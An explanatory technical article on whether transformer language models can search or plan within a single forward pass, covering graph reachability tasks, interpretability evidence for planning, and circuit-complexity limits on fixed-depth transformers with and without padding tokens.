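# Search and Planning Inside Transformers Without Chain of Thought

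## One forward pass, and what counts as search or planning

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. To write an answer, a language model runs the text so far through its layers, picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the longer text through again. Each run is called a forward pass. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and each token in it requires its own forward pass.

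Search and planning are the usual methods for problems in which the right first step depends on what comes later, such as finding a route through a city or choosing a move in chess. A conventional program searches in a loop that runs for as long as the problem requires, but a transformer's forward pass sends the input through a fixed number of layers to produce a token. Whether a transformer can still search or plan within one pass is partly a question for complexity theory and partly an empirical one, studied by training networks and examining their internals. The answer matters for overseeing AI systems because people can read a chain of thought far more easily than the numbers inside a network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) starts from the observation that a transformer can carry out long serial reasoning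 only by writing some of it down.

### From prompt to token

The model first looks up an embedding for each token of the prompt, which is a vector, or list of numbers, learned in training. It also takes into account the token's position in the sequence. From then on, it keeps one vector per position. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Interpretability researchers call the running sum at each position, from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. The networks in this field can be tiny. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained one with 8 layers, vectors of 128 numbers and 1.6 million parameters to find paths in graphs.

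A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query vector, which the model compares with a key vector at every position it can read. The comparison gives a set of weights

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q$ is the query, $K$ holds the keys, $d$ is their dimension, and softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The position then takes in a weighted average of what the other positions offer. Most models run several such comparisons side by side in each layer, and each of them is an attention head. The feedforward part of the layer (often called the MLP) comes next, and it transforms the vector at each position separately, with no view of the others. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per token of its vocabulary and draws the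 next token from those scores.

In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the graph problems below, if the question comes after the description of the graph, the vectors for the description cannot depend on the question, so all goal-directed computation must happen at the last few positions.

Within a layer, all positions go through these operations at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no extra layers between input and output. It does increase depth slightly as Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it, which is by counting operations on two numbers, such as one addition, along the longest chain from input to output. Attention adds up numbers from across the prompt, and adding $T$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, their upper bound on the depth is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$,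 so doubling the prompt adds 8 operations and making it a thousand times longer adds about 80.

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information can move up from one layer to the next and to the right through attention, but it cannot move down. A vector that layer 10 produces at position 50 can feed layer 11 at position 51 or position 500, but it cannot feed layer 3 at any position. Later passes can therefore use the unwritten work of earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced it, so any chain of unwritten steps ends at the top layer. Information can return to the first layer only as a token, so the model has to write whatever it needs to work on again from there. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that each pass of a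 current reasoning model ends in a sampling step, and the next pass receives the sampled token as ordinary input.

### A small graph with a dead end

Graph problems let researchers control how many steps a problem needs. A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by one-way arrows, called edges. Here is one with eight of each:

```
4 → 7 → 1 → 6
4 → 2 → 5 → 8
    2 → 3 → 5
```

Let 4 be the start and 8 the goal. The reachability task is to decide whether any path leads from the start to the goal. Here one does, but there would be none from 7, because that arm ends at 6. The shortest-path task is to find the route with the fewest edges, which is 4, 2, 5, 8. The detour through 3 also reaches 8 but has one more edge. The next-hop task is to find only the first vertex after the start on a path to the goal. The answer is 2, because 8 is reachable from 2 but not from 7. The next-hop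 task therefore amounts to checking whether the goal is reachable from each neighbour of the start.

To hand such a graph to a transformer, Xu and colleagues write it as a list of edges, two tokens per edge, with a separator between edges and a second kind of marker around the question. With a bar and a slash standing in for those markers, the example becomes

```
5 8 | 4 7 | 3 5 | 2 3 | 7 1 | 4 2 | 1 6 | 2 5 / 4 8 /
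```

which is 27 tokens. The model must produce the token 2 from its vector at the final slash. Xu and colleagues shuffle the edges and assign the vertex numbers at random for every graph, so neither the order of the list nor the numbers give anything away.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) also poses the problem in plain language, translating edges into conditionals. For example, if Alice is a mammal, she has fur; if she has fur, she sheds; if she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. Asked to prove from "Alice is a mammal" that she can shiver, a model should first write that she is warm-blooded. Inferring that she has fur is equally valid but doesn't help prove that she can shiver. Finding a proof in this simple logic is equivalent to finding a path in a graph, so results on numbered vertices may bear on reasoning more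 generally.

An instance's difficulty depends on its lookahead, the number of steps beyond the start that a solver must examine to determine the right first step. Kim and He define it as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing path from the start, whichever is smaller. In the example, both are 3. If the wrong arm stopped at 7, the lookahead would fall to 1, since the solver could rule out 7 after one step and choose 2 by elimination. Xu and colleagues use graphs in which several equally long arms leave the start, and they count the vertices along an arm, which gives the same number. They exclude arms of length two because the correct first vertex is then right beside the goal in the edge list, and a model can succeed by copying it.

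Letting the model write the whole path does not remove the difficulty, at least if it writes the path from start to goal. After writing 4, the model must choose between 7 and 2 in one forward pass, before it has written anything about where either leads. Later steps are easier, and in a graph made of separate arms they only require reading off the next edge. Kim and He call a bad choice a "wrong turn" and argue that, in the worst case, a model can avoid one only by searching within its forward pass. Writing out the search itself would help. The model could work backwards from the goal, writing 8, then 5, then 2, with a simple look-up at each token, or it could write out an exploration that goes down one arm and returns.

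### Search, planning and their substitutes

Search here means a computation that takes a given problem, works out where possible steps lead, and uses the results to pick an answer. The amount of search can vary. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) describes a search tree that can be as small as the current position and its immediate successors or as large as the entire remaining game. Most chess programs stop in between and use a rule of thumb to evaluate the positions where they stop.

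Planning is the use of a representation of later steps, or of a goal, to choose the present step. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They argue that a network playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban meets this standard. That network is recurrent, meaning that it runs the same layers repeatedly, which a transformer does not do within a single forward pass. Research on language models tends to use less demanding definitions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to produce both that word and a context that fits it. The model need not have considered an alternative word. Planning and search can therefore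 occur separately. Answering a yes-or-no reachability question requires search but involves no action to plan, and a model could follow a remembered plan without searching.

A heuristic here is a rule that gets an answer from features of the present situation without following steps to see where they lead. In the example graph, vertex 2 has two outgoing edges and vertex 7 has one, so the rule "take the neighbour with more outgoing edges" happens to give the correct answer. If the goal is changed to 6, the rule still gives 2, which is now wrong. "Heuristic" can also mean a way of ranking options to guide a search. *What's the Plan?* (2024) uses language models in this way, to rank actions inside a conventional planner. A memorised answer is narrower than any rule because it links one stored output to one stored input, so it fails when the vertices are renumbered.

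These definitions are easy to apply to a list of edges but harder to apply elsewhere. Someone can get out of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall, provided all the walls connect to the outer boundary. Each decision depends only on the stretch of wall under the hand, so no single decision involves search, but the walk as a whole enters dead ends and comes back out of them, much as a depth-first search does. Similarly, when a model writes out its exploration of a graph, each forward pass does something fairly local and the search is spread over the text. If the model must name the next hop immediately, any search has to happen within a single pass.

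Chess presents the opposite difficulty. A player who knows an opening by heart may instantly play a move whose purpose shows only several moves later, although the analysis behind it was done long ago, perhaps by someone else. An observer can't tell from the move alone whether the player calculated it or remembered it, but changing the position might help. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to the network behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, which they run for one pass per move with its external search switched off. They discard puzzles that a weaker network can solve. They then alter each remaining position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and keep the alterations that substantially change the strong network's choice but hardly affect the weaker one. A shallow pattern-matcher should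 miss such differences. The filter makes look-ahead more likely in the remaining positions but doesn't guarantee it, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### Five things "the model plans" can mean

Writers use the phrase for findings of very different strength. The five claims below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Later content can be decoded. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, predicts something the model will produce later. This alone shows little. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on: a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task involves no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports this gap in actual language models. Most of those it tested, including Qwen3 models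 up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion, hold information compatible with a plan at a line break and yet condition their output on the last word.

2. The later content causes the present output. To show this, researchers have to intervene. One method is activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another and records what changes; another is to suppress a particular internal feature. In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest case, a representation of "accountant" leads a model to write "an" and not "a" before it. They contrast this with a model completing "The capital of Texas is". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, but the word "is" would have come next in any event. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language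 Models*, add a requirement about the stretch in between. Suppressing the feature has to change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned one, and remove the planned token from the text. A feature that matters only just before its word appears counts as improvisation.

3. The choice depends on several future steps. "An accountant" reaches one word ahead, and one word is a short plan. In the example graph, replace the edge 5 → 8 with 6 → 8. No edge within two steps of the start has changed, but the correct next hop is now 7. A model that switches its answer accordingly, on this and many similar pairs, has an output that depends on the third step. For chess, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with large differences from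 one position to another.

4. The model compares alternatives. A model can satisfy the third claim without doing so. Tracing back from 8 gives 5, then 2, then 4, and solves the example without ever touching 7, 1 or 6. Xu and colleagues find attention patterns in their small transformer that suggest a backward strategy of this kind. Evidence for comparison has to show the model working on an option it then rejects, as when Bush and colleagues watch the Sokoban network form a tempting route, drop it as infeasible and build a longer one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that language models retain information about correct continuations they do not go on to use. That is a step in this direction, although a network can hold information about an alternative without evaluating it.

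5. One procedure works on new instances. The model applies the same method to graphs, positions or texts unlike those it trained on, and the method is what produces its answers. Success on unseen examples counts towards this but may cover only a limited range. Kim and He trained a model on lookaheads up to 12, and it coped with 13 and 14 and with nothing beyond.

The order is not strict, because a backward tracer that works on every graph of a given size satisfies the fifth claim but not the fourth. A stronger claim in one domain also doesn't support a weaker one in another. For example, a chess network's reliance on its third move is not evidence of how a language model chooses a rhyme.

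### Expressible, learnable, used

A transformer can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it. For graphs up to a given size there are finitely many inputs, so a large enough network could store the answer to each. The interesting results therefore restrict the network's size or let the graphs grow. Under such conditions, and assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve reachability on graphs of every size. These results cover all possible weights, including those that training would never reach.

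Learnability is whether training finds weights that perform the task, and it depends on the training examples as much as on the architecture. Kim and He trained transformers with the same architecture on different collections of graphs. Random graphs seldom need much lookahead, and a model trained on them did badly on deeper instances, including some at depths that appeared in its training data. A model trained on graphs built to cover all depths evenly and to make shortcuts useless was close to perfect. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a task is inexpressible. Proving that suitable weights exist is also only weak evidence that training will find them. Kim and He make this second point about a well-known theorem that transformers with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, which leaves open whether anyone can train them to do so.

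A trained network may contain a working search procedure and still choose its output in some other way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) looks at puzzles that a chess network "forgets" and asks whether its look-ahead mechanism failed or ran normally and was overridden. Its conclusion is in the subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". Experiments on small models trained only on graphs cannot show whether a language model relies on search, because a language model learned from ordinary text and had many easier ways to predict the next word.

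## Why a fixed number of layers cannot solve reachability on graphs of every size

The best-known limit on what one forward pass can do comes from circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a network of logic gates must be to solve a problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that a certain kind of shallow circuit can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve reachability on graphs of every size, but nobody has proved it.

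### Circuits, memory and complexity classes

A circuit takes a fixed number of input bits and passes them through gates, with no loops, until one gate outputs the answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on unlimited parallel hardware. Solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$, and circuit complexity theory studies how their size and depth grow with $n$.

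The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, meaning at most $n^c$ gates for $n$ input bits and some fixed $c$. No family of these circuits can tell whether most of its input bits are 1, or whether the number of 1s is odd. TC0 circuits may also use majority gates or, equivalently, threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) $k$ of their inputs are 1. With these gates, circuits can sort or multiply numbers in constant depth.

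| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Majority-gate circuits of constant depth and polynomial size | Multiplying two $n$-bit numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to $\log n$ | Evaluating a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs |
| L | Programs with about $\log n$ bits of working memory | Undirected reachability |
| NL | The same, but the program may branch, and one successful branch is enough | Directed reachability |
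| TC1 | Majority-gate circuits of polynomial size, with depth proportional to $\log n$ | Evaluating a given majority-gate circuit of logarithmic depth |

Each class in the table contains all the classes above it, and nobody has proved that any class is larger than the one just above it.

Storing one position in an input of length $n$ takes about $\log n$ bits, so the memory limit in L and NL leaves room for a fixed number of positions but not for a list of visited vertices. Directed reachability is in NL because following a path only requires storing the current vertex and the number of steps so far. In the previous section's example graph, one branch of the program goes from 4 through 2 and 5 to 8 and succeeds, while another goes from 4 through 7 and 1 to 6 and fails. The program still accepts because only one branch needs to succeed.

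Directed reachability is also as hard as any problem in NL. A program with $\log n$ bits of memory has only polynomially many possible states. If each state is a vertex and each step the program could take is an arrow, the program succeeds exactly when a path leads from its initial state to a successful one. Every NL problem can therefore be translated into a reachability problem, and the translation is simple enough for AC0 circuits. Theorists call a problem with this property complete for its class.

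Reachability on undirected graphs, where every edge runs both ways, is probably easier. Omer Reingold showed in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space* (2008) that a deterministic program can solve it with $O(\log n)$ memory, and the problem is complete for L. Papers on transformers tend to blur the two versions. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) introduces reachability as complete for log-space machines, citing Reingold among others, then proves its theorem for directed graphs and later calls the directed problem NL-complete. This causes little trouble because the undirected problem is a special case of the directed one, with each edge replaced by two arrows. However, an impossibility proof for undirected graphs has to assume that TC0 is smaller than L, while one for directed graphs needs only the weaker assumption that TC0 is smaller than NL, which contains L.

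### Turning layers into gates

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that everything a transformer computes at one position fits into $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ can be any constant. That is enough to store the indices of a few positions, but too little to hold a copy of a long prompt.

The proof relies on the fact that a function of $c \log n$ bits has a truth table with only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ rows, one for each possible input. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and $c = 2$, that is 1,024², or about a million, rows. A circuit can compute the function with one AND gate for each row, preceded by NOT gates where needed, and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the rows where that bit is 1. The circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size, however complicated the function is.

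The truth table handles every operation that involves only one or two positions: looking up an embedding, comparing a query with a key, or running the feedforward part of a layer. It fails for the sums in attention, which combine numbers from all $n$ positions. These sums need threshold gates, which can add $n$ numbers of this length, with the rounding that computers use, in some constant depth $d_\oplus$.

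One layer then requires five stages. The circuit computes all the attention scores (depth 3), adds them up so that it can normalise them ($d_\oplus$), multiplies each position's vector by its normalised weight (3), adds the results ($d_\oplus$) and runs the feedforward part (3). Different positions and heads do this side by side. With another 3 levels for the embeddings, a transformer of $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

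$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

For an 8-layer network like the one Xu and colleagues trained, this depth is $75 + 16d_\oplus$. It does not grow with the prompt length $n$, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of depth does, because a threshold gate can take thousands of inputs at once instead of two.

If the circuits for different input lengths need not be related, a family of circuits can "solve" problems that no computer can solve. For example, the question of whether the $n$th computer program ever halts can be posed as a string of $n$ ones. Each length has only one such string, so the circuit for that length can have the right answer built in. To exclude such cases, theorists require the family to be uniform, which means that some simple program can produce the circuit for any given length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a program with $\log n$ memory can print their circuits one gate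 after another. They pad sub-circuits of the same kind to equal size, so the program can calculate where each one's output lies and needs to store only the layer and position it has reached.

Later proofs strengthened this result. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) traces how the uniformity condition became stricter. Early work on a simplified kind of attention had no such condition, while later work required that a program be able to answer any question about a gate or a wire in time proportional to $\log n$. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) extends the argument to some transformers whose weights change with $n$. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) relaxes the limit on precision, showing that softmax transformers stay within TC0 even when they compute with polynomially many bits per number.

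Transformers are fast to train at scale because they process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism also limits what transformers can compute, and that any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

### Extra width and padding tokens

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that making the network wider as the graphs grow doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. They measure width as the dimension of the vectors or as the number of padding tokens, which carry no content but give the model more positions to compute at. If either grows as a polynomial in $n$, the transformer still computes only functions in uniform TC0, provided the number of layers stays fixed and a program with $\log n$ memory can produce the weights.

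Padding the input with $n^3$ tokens makes its length $n + n^3$. A circuit whose size is polynomial in that length is also polynomial in $n$, with no change in depth. Wider vectors are too long for a truth table, but a circuit can do without one because a layer consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which threshold circuits can perform on long numbers in constant depth.

Padding does help within TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove a converse, that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in uniform TC0. They assume an idealised attention head that averages only over the positions with the highest score. Their proof uses an older theorem that uniform TC0 contains exactly the problems expressible in a logic with the quantifiers "for some position", "for all positions" and "for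 most pairs of positions". For example, to evaluate the formula "for some vertex $v$ there is an edge from $i$ to $v$ and an edge from $v$ to $j$", the transformer uses one padding token for each combination of $i$, $v$ and $j$. Each token looks up its two edges. A later layer then averages the results over all tokens with the same $i$ and $j$, and an average above zero means that a suitable $v$ exists. Each level of nesting in the formula takes another layer.

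*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) reaches the same class, for numbers of logarithmic length, by simulating a circuit more directly. The construction gives each gate its own token and stores the wiring in the position encodings. One attention layer copies finished values to the places where a gate needs them, and the next averages them so that the model can compare the average with the gate's threshold.

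Reachability becomes difficult in the logical version because a formula has a fixed length. It can describe a path of two steps or of ten, but to describe paths of every length it would have to capture all of NL.

### The impossibility argument

The argument for directed graphs has three premises.

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and with values of about $\log n$ bits, computes only functions in uniform TC0. (Theorem)
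2. Directed reachability is complete for NL, through translations that TC0 circuits can carry out. (Theorem)
3. Uniform TC0 does not contain all of NL. (Conjecture)

Suppose such a transformer solved directed reachability on graphs of every size. By the first premise, a uniform family of TC0 circuits would solve it too. By the second, putting a translating circuit in front of each of those circuits would solve any problem in NL in constant depth. TC0, NC1, L and NL would then all be the same class, which contradicts the third premise.

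For undirected graphs, L takes the place of NL. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) consider only this case in *Let Me Think!* and state the assumption explicitly. They study a problem in which a vertex $s$ is connected to exactly one of two others, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the solver has to say which. They prove it hard by reducing ordinary undirected reachability to it. Adding a new start with arrows to $t_1$ and $t_2$ and making $s$ the goal turns this problem into the next-hop task, because the correct first step is whichever of the two is connected to $s$. So under the same assumption, no fixed number of layers can solve the next-hop task on graphs of every size.

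The argument also applies to deciding whether the shortest path from start to goal has at most $k$ edges, if every edge counts the same and $k$ is part of the input. A shortest path never visits a vertex twice, so in a graph with $N$ vertices it has at most $N - 1$ edges. Any method that answers the distance question can therefore decide reachability by setting $k = N - 1$. The distance question is also no harder than directed reachability, because an NL program can count its steps and stop after $k$.

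Even on undirected graphs, deciding whether two vertices are within a given distance is as hard as directed reachability. Given a directed graph with $N$ vertices, we make $N + 1$ copies of its vertex set and arrange them in columns. We then add undirected edges from each vertex to its own copy in the next column and to the copy there of every vertex it has an arrow to. A path from the start in the first column to the goal in the last has at least $N$ edges. It has exactly $N$ only if every step moves forward one column, so that each step either follows an original arrow or stays at the same original vertex. The goal is therefore reachable in the directed graph exactly when this distance is at most $N$.

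If $k$ is fixed, however, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can check for a path of at most $k$ edges, even without majority gates. It tests every choice of the $k-1$ vertices in between at the same time, which takes $N^{k-1}$ combinations. For three edges and 8 vertices that is 64 combinations, but for 12 edges and 100 vertices it is $10^{22}$. The impossibility argument therefore applies only when the necessary lookahead grows with the graph. Even with a fixed lookahead, there can be far too many combinations to test.

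### How much rests on the conjecture

Theorists are a long way from proving the third premise, that TC0 is smaller than NL. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that transformers cannot solve, but even to include the satisfiability of logical formulas, a standard hard problem, they have to assume that TC0 differs from NP. They do cite one separation that needs no such assumption, Eric Allender's 1999 proof that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant of a matrix. Theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NL largely because otherwise everything a program can do with a few pointers into its input, including nondeterministic branching, could run in constant time on parallel hardware.

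Padded transformers of fixed depth can solve everything in uniform TC0, so a proof that none of them solves directed reachability would also prove the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NL. For unpadded transformers, it may be possible to prove impossibility without first proving that conjecture. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, conjecture that unpadded transformers with about $\log n$ bits per position cannot solve everything in uniform TC0, unless TC0 circuits gain nothing from growing beyond some fixed polynomial size. Nobody knows whether they do. A later section covers other bounds for narrow models, which count the bits that positions communicate.

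Merrill and Sabharwal propose testing such conjectures by training a transformer on a problem that theorists believe lies outside TC0. If it generalised perfectly to harder instances than those it trained on, that would hint that the belief is wrong, but would not prove it, because any test ends at some finite size.

For a broader kind of planning, the impossibility result does not depend on the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal include AI planning in their list and cite Tom Bylander's 1991 analysis. In that analysis, the input describes a situation as a set of true or false facts, along with actions that change them. Thirty facts give about a billion possible situations, so the graph to search is much larger than its description. Deciding whether a plan exists is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that programs can solve with polynomial memory. PSPACE is provably larger than L, which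 contains uniform TC0, so no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for inputs of every size.

### Precision and uniformity

Real models use a fixed number of bits for each number, usually 16 or 32, regardless of prompt length. This limit is stricter than $\log n$ bits, which makes the impossibility result stronger. Svete and colleagues compare many idealisations of padded transformers and find that the problems they can solve depend on precision and depth. The kind of attention makes no difference, and neither does the width, provided that each position has at least about $\log n$ bits in total. At fixed depth, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in uniform AC0 if precision is constant, and exactly those in uniform TC0 if it is logarithmic or polynomial.

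For constant precision, the conjecture is not needed, because reachability is provably outside AC0. Any string of bits can be turned into a graph with two rows of vertices, where each bit sets the arrows from one column to the next. For a 0 the arrows stay in their row, and for a 1 they switch rows. A path then leads from the left end of the upper row to the right end of the lower row exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Each arrow depends on a single bit, so an AC0 circuit for reachability could also tell odd from even, which no AC0 circuit can do. This argument does not rule out TC0 circuits for reachability, because TC0 circuits can count.

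The difference between fixed and growing precision matters only at prompt lengths that nobody will reach. Numbering the positions in a million-token prompt takes only 20 bits, so a 32-bit number is longer than $\log n$ at every prompt length now in use.

The uniformity condition is also mild, since a released language model has one set of weights for prompts of every length. Most of the argument would hold without it, because Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a version of their circuit result without uniformity. We would only have to assume the stronger conjecture that no TC0 family, uniform or not, can solve every problem in NL.

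### Worst cases and particular sizes

The argument applies to solvers that are correct on every graph. Kim and He found that random graphs seldom need much lookahead, so a transformer could answer correctly on almost all of them and still fail on rare ones. Merrill and Sabharwal note that such results often extend to approximate solutions, but only for problems where approximation has also been proved hard. Mirtaheri and colleagues partly extend the argument to solvers that are sometimes wrong. Assuming that TC0 does not contain L, they show that if a solver takes a majority vote over polynomially many answers, each with a chain of thought of at most constant length, its accuracy on their two-way choice approaches one half as graphs grow, though they do not show how quickly.

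The argument also doesn't give a size at which a model must fail, because it concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and its constants are enormous. The 8-layer network uses vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each position holds 2,048 bits, so the truth table for one feedforward step would have $2^{2048}$ rows, a number with 617 digits. For the 27 tokens of the example graph, expressing that size as a power of $n$ takes an exponent of about 431. A circuit that large could store the answers for all $2^{56}$ graphs on 8 vertices many times over.

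For any single graph size, a network with few layers can store all the answers if it is wide enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that far less width is needed if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the number of vertices. The impossibility result therefore does not explain why a trained model fails on graphs with 50 vertices, and it does not rule out a model that succeeds on them.

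## How far a model can see as layers are added

Real models process only graphs of limited size, so it matters how long a path a given number of layers can follow. If each layer extended a path by one edge, a 32-layer model could follow at most about 32 edges. A method from parallel computing reaches much farther by doubling the distance in every round.

### Doubling on a chain

In an example graph, nine vertices numbered 0 to 8 form a row, with an edge from each to the next. Each vertex stores a pointer to one vertex it can reach. At first this is the next vertex, except that vertex 8, which has no outgoing edge, points to itself. In each round, every vertex replaces its pointer with the pointer stored at the vertex it points to.

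Vertex 0 starts with 1 in its note. In the first round it copies the 2 from vertex 1's note. Vertex 2 replaces its 3 with a 4 in the same round, so vertex 0 gets 4 from vertex 2 in the second round. In the third round it gets 8 from vertex 4.

| Rounds completed | Note at vertex 0 | Edges covered by doubling | Edges covered when adding one per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
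| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Adding one edge per round would take seven rounds to cover this chain. For a chain of 1,024 edges, doubling takes 10 rounds, while adding one edge per round takes 1,023.

Attention can do one such look-up per layer, with the note as the query, each position's own vertex number as the key, and the note stored at that position as the value. A position that joined a known stretch onto each end of its own could triple the length of its stretch in each layer, a possibility that comes up again with trained networks.

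Doubling only works if the model extends paths from all the vertices at once. It has to compute the path from vertex 4 to vertex 8 before it can use that path for vertex 0, and in a large graph most of the paths it computes will be irrelevant to the query. A solver that searches forwards from the start, or backwards from the goal, avoids much of this work but advances only one edge at a time.

### Every pair of vertices at once

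One note per vertex is not enough on a branching graph, because a vertex may lead to many others. In their work on logarithmic depth, Merrill and Sabharwal therefore give every pair of vertices its own token. The input begins with the graph's adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if there is an edge from $i$ to $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix takes up $n^2$ tokens for a graph with $n$ vertices. It is followed by $n^3$ padding tokens, one for each ordered triple of vertices, and then by the start and the goal.

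The token for a pair holds a value $B_\ell(i,j)$, which is true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from $i$ to $j$. The padding token for a triple holds $C_\ell(i,k,j)$, which is true if paths of at most half that length lead from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. The two kinds of value determine each other in turn:

$$B_0(i,j) \iff \text{there is an edge } i \to j, \text{ or } i = j$$

$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

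$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \text{ for some } k$$

Because each vertex counts as connected to itself, the rounds also find paths whose lengths are not powers of two. In the eight-vertex graph from the first section, the path 4 → 2 → 5 → 8 has three edges. The first round joins 4 → 2 to 2 → 5, which makes $B_1(4,5)$ true. The second round joins that path to the edge 5 → 8, which also counts as a path of at most two edges, and this makes $B_2(4,8)$ true.

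Each round takes two layers and uses the padding in the same way as the logical formulas in the previous section. The padding tokens update $C$ in one layer, and the pair tokens average over the midpoints in the next. The feedforward part then compares each average with $1/(2n)$, which is half of what a single working midpoint contributes, and writes an exact 1 or 0 for the next round.

If the goal is reachable at all, some path reaches it in fewer than $n$ edges, so $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds are enough (the brackets mean rounding up). The construction also has 17 layers before the first round. Fifteen of them only work out coordinates. The token at position 500, say, has to find out which row and column of the grid it stands for, which means dividing its position by $n$, and one such division takes seven layers here. After the last round, one more layer reads off the entry for the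 start and the goal. The total is

$$17 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1 = 18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil \text{ layers.}$$

The two search layers have the same weights in every round. A looped transformer, which runs one block of layers repeatedly, can therefore handle graphs of any size if it runs the block enough times and has enough padding. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the same network is an ordinary transformer.

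The finished grid covers all pairs of vertices, so a couple of extra layers could also compute the next hop, which is a neighbour of the start whose row has a 1 in the goal's column.

### Depth and padding in numbers

A 32-layer transformer has 14 layers left for the search, enough for seven rounds and therefore $2^7 = 128$ vertices. An 80-layer transformer has 62 left, enough for 31 rounds and about 2.1 billion vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal give both figures and name OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as language models of these depths.

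They also give a simpler formula, by which $d$ layers are enough for any graph with at most $2^{(d-20)/2}$ vertices. This gives 64 vertices for 32 layers and about 1.07 billion for 80, half the earlier figures. Rounding $\log_2 n$ up adds less than one round, but the simpler formula always allows for a whole one. When $n$ is a power of two, no rounding is needed, so the extra round halves the number of vertices the formula allows.

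The table adds the number of tokens that the construction requires.

| Layers | Rounds | Vertices | Tokens for the graph | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 32 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 | about 2.1 million |
| 38 | 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 billion |
| 80 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 10²⁸ |

Merrill and Sabharwal call the limit for 80 layers "practically unbounded", which is right as far as depth goes, but no computer could process the 10²⁸ tokens required. Even for a graph with 128 vertices and 200 edges, the construction adds two million blank tokens to an edge list of about 600. A model with room for a million tokens in total could fit a graph of at most 99 vertices. That takes seven rounds, or 32 layers, so with this construction an 80-layer model with the same room would do no better than a 32-layer one.

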